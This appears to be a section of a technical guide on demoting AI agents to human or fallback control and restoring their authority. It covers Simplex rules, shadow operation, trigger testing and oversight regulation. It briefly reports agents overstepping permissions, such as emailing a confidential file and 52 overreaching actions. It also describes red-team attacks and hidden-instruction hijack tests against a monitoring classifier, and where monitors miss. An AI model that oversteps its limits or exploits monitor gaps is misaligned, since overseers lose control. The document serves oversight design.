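The Neural Simplex Architecture of Phan and colleagues returns control automatically, whereas the original Simplex design relied on an operator to do it. Their simulated rover has a top speed of 0.8 metres per second and needs 0.2 metres to stop at that speed. Adding a safety distance of 0.2 metres and a sensor allowance of 0.01 metres gives a threshold of 0.41 metres. When the rover is at full speed, the baseline controller takes over if the next command would bring the rover within that distance of an obstacle. The neural controller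 gets control back only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 metres away. The rover can cover the extra 0.4 metres in five time steps, so another demotion can't follow immediately.

For an artificial pancreas, which controls insulin doses, Phan and colleagues used a rule that returns control to the neural controller only if the trigger wouldn't fire during a simulation of the controller's next ten steps.

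A poor rule for restoring authority doesn't endanger a Simplex system, because the decision module still rejects any command that would leave the recoverable region. An uncertainty trigger, by contrast, misses some failures, so restoring authority too early can cause one. The operator needs evidence that the system has recovered, but demotion stops the agent from producing it. Once a person has taken over, the agent produces no successes or failures, so a month without incidents is evidence only of the person's performance.

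Shadow operation restores some of this evidence. The demoted system keeps proposing actions while the fallback acts, and the operator scores the proposals. Phan and colleagues ran their neural controller this way, simulated the outcome of each proposed command, and retrained the controller on the results. From the same 1,000 starting points, the rover set off the trigger 100 times before retraining and 8 times after, and it reached its target 865 times before and 970 times after.

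That retraining penalised the controller for setting off the trigger. The penalty was safe because the rover's trigger depends on speed and distance, not on a confidence score that the controller could inflate.

Shadow operation is less informative for software agents. Each proposal starts from a situation the person created, so the test doesn't show how the agent would handle the results of its own mistakes. When the agent and the person disagree, either could be wrong. Running whole tasks in a copy of the workspace helps with both problems, because the agent has to work with the results of its earlier actions and the operator can check the outcome. The operator can then restore authority one level at a time, starting with actions that are easy to undo.

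A long demotion should also be hard to end by accident. If a Claude Code user says "don't push" in conversation, the classifier blocks pushes until the user lifts the restriction, and the agent can't lift it by deciding that the reason for it has passed. But the restriction can disappear if the program shortens the conversation and drops that message. A demotion made through the settings, such as blocking file reads outside the project folder, is more durable because it applies to every later session until someone removes the setting.

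### Testing the whole rule

A designer has to test the trigger together with its counters, fallback and return rule, because the switch can work badly even when the signal that triggers it is good. The work has five steps.

1. **Replay past cases.** Choose the threshold on one set of cases, freeze it, and measure its performance on another.
2. **Run complete sessions with no fault.** Count how many end in a demotion, how long each demotion lasts and how much work it spoils.
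3. **Plant failures.** Give each one a safe twin, so that the test measures misses and false alarms on equally suspicious cases.
4. **Measure the warning time.** Count from the alarm to the last moment when the fallback could still prevent the harm.
5. **Compare the trigger with simpler rules.** Use the same fallback for all of them.

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, show why the threshold should be tested on cases that weren't used to choose it. They had 16 AI systems audit 750 patient records and sent each system's least confident answers to a reviewer, whom they assumed to be right 90% of the time. They chose each threshold on half the records and tested it on the other half, where it passed only if the lower 95% confidence bound on accuracy met the target. Of the thresholds that only just met the target on the first half, 46% passed. When they required an extra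 five percentage points on the first half, 95% passed.

Replay was valid there because each system had finished its audit before anyone decided whether to review it. If a trigger blocks a command halfway through a task, the agent will do something else next, and an old log doesn't contain that action. Chatrath and colleagues therefore require new runs, with the trigger active, for any rule that changes what happens next.

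They also calculate how accurate the reviewers must be. The rule for Claude Sonnet 5 would meet a 76% accuracy target if reviewers got at least 67.7% of the flagged cases right. The rule for GPT-5.6 Luna would require 89.0%. An operator can check whether reviewers reach such a figure by having them work through a sample of flagged cases.

Planted failures lose their value as tests once developers have tuned the monitor to catch them, so attacks the developers have not seen are a better guide to how it will handle new ones. Anthropic had the safety company Apollo Research attack auto mode, strengthened the classifier using some of the successful attacks, and then had Apollo retest it on others that Anthropic had not seen. The strengthened classifier caught about half of the unseen attacks that the original had missed, and missed about 2% of those the original had caught.

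The designer should measure warning time up to the harmful action, because measuring up to when someone notices the harm overstates it. If an agent emails a confidential file at step 40 and the client complains the next day, an alarm at step 45 comes well before the complaint but too late to stop the email. The designer should also subtract the time the fallback needs, such as six minutes for a reviewer to read the history.

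### What the trigger has to beat

The simplest comparison, with never demoting the system, shows whether the trigger and fallback together help. Comparing with random demotion at the same rate shows how much of that benefit comes from the signal. Comparing with fixed permissions based only on the stakes shows whether the designer needed a signal at all.

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, 1% of which would fail without review. A failure causes 1,000 units of harm for each of 50 irreversible actions and 10 units for each of the others. Every rule except the one that never demotes sends 50 actions to a reviewer, who prevents every failure among them. The uncertainty trigger finds 60% of the failures among both kinds of action.

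| Rule | Expected failures prevented | Expected loss remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Never demote | 0 of 10 | 595 |
| Demote at random | 0.5 | 565 |
| Uncertainty trigger | 6 | 238 |
| Review all irreversible actions | 0.5 | 95 |

The fixed rule prevents no more failures than chance but leaves the smallest loss. If the test had counted only failures, the uncertainty trigger would have ranked first. Adding the trigger could still help with the other 950 actions.

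Chatrath and colleagues didn't include a random rule, but their figures allow a rough estimate of its effect. Claude Sonnet 5 got 72.5% of audits right alone. Sending a random 29.6% of them to the assumed reviewer would raise accuracy to about 78%, while sending the least confident 29.6% raised it to 85.6%. GPT-5.4 got 72.8% right alone. Sending a random 39.2% to the reviewer would raise accuracy to about 80%, while sending the least confident 39.2% raised it to 82.8%. Most of GPT-5.4's improvement therefore came from having a reviewer, and most of Sonnet 5's came from the confidence signal.

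Some monitors fail this comparison. In Wu and colleagues' test, a guard model called TS-Guard blocked the harmful command in 8.8% of the dangerous tasks and also blocked 8.8% of the safe twins, which is no better than random blocking.

### How many cases a claim needs

By the rule of three, if a test of n independent cases produces no failures, the true failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. A system with failure rate p passes all n cases with probability (1 − p)^n, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3.

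By this calculation, the designer needs about 300 cases without a miss to claim a miss rate below 1%, or about 470 if there is one miss. To claim that fewer than one ordinary session in 1,000 ends in a needless demotion, the designer needs 3,000 sessions without one. Even if Anthropic's classifier had caught all 52 real overreaching actions, the test would have shown only that its miss rate was below about 6%.

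The cases have to be independent. Anthropic commissioned a test that used hidden instructions to try to hijack its models in 72 scenarios, ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three models running in auto mode. If every attempt counts separately, the success rate for attacks of this kind is below about 0.4%. But ten attempts at one scenario are close to repeats of the same case. Counting only the scenarios raises the limit to about 4%, which is the safer figure for attacks that nobody has tried yet.

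Chatrath and colleagues require a new test after a material change to the model, its tools or the kind of work it does. If only the costs or the target change, an operator can recalculate from old records.

### What regulators ask for

The European Union's AI Act regulates "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware that they may over-rely on it, override its output, and interrupt it so that it halts in a safe state. Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life, and mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to make it robust. Neither article requires an uncertainty trigger or sets a detection rate. A trigger that hands decisions to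 an inattentive reviewer could satisfy a compliance checklist without providing the effective oversight that Article 14 requires.

The Act originally set these duties to start on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk uses. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that existing EU safety laws cover. Operators should check the date in force for their type of system.

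The voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023, comes closer to describing a demotion. It calls for organisations to have mechanisms, and people responsible for them, to override or switch off systems that don't perform as intended. It also calls for evidence that a system can fail safely, particularly when it operates beyond the limits of its knowledge. Organisations choose the signal, threshold and acceptable error rate themselves.
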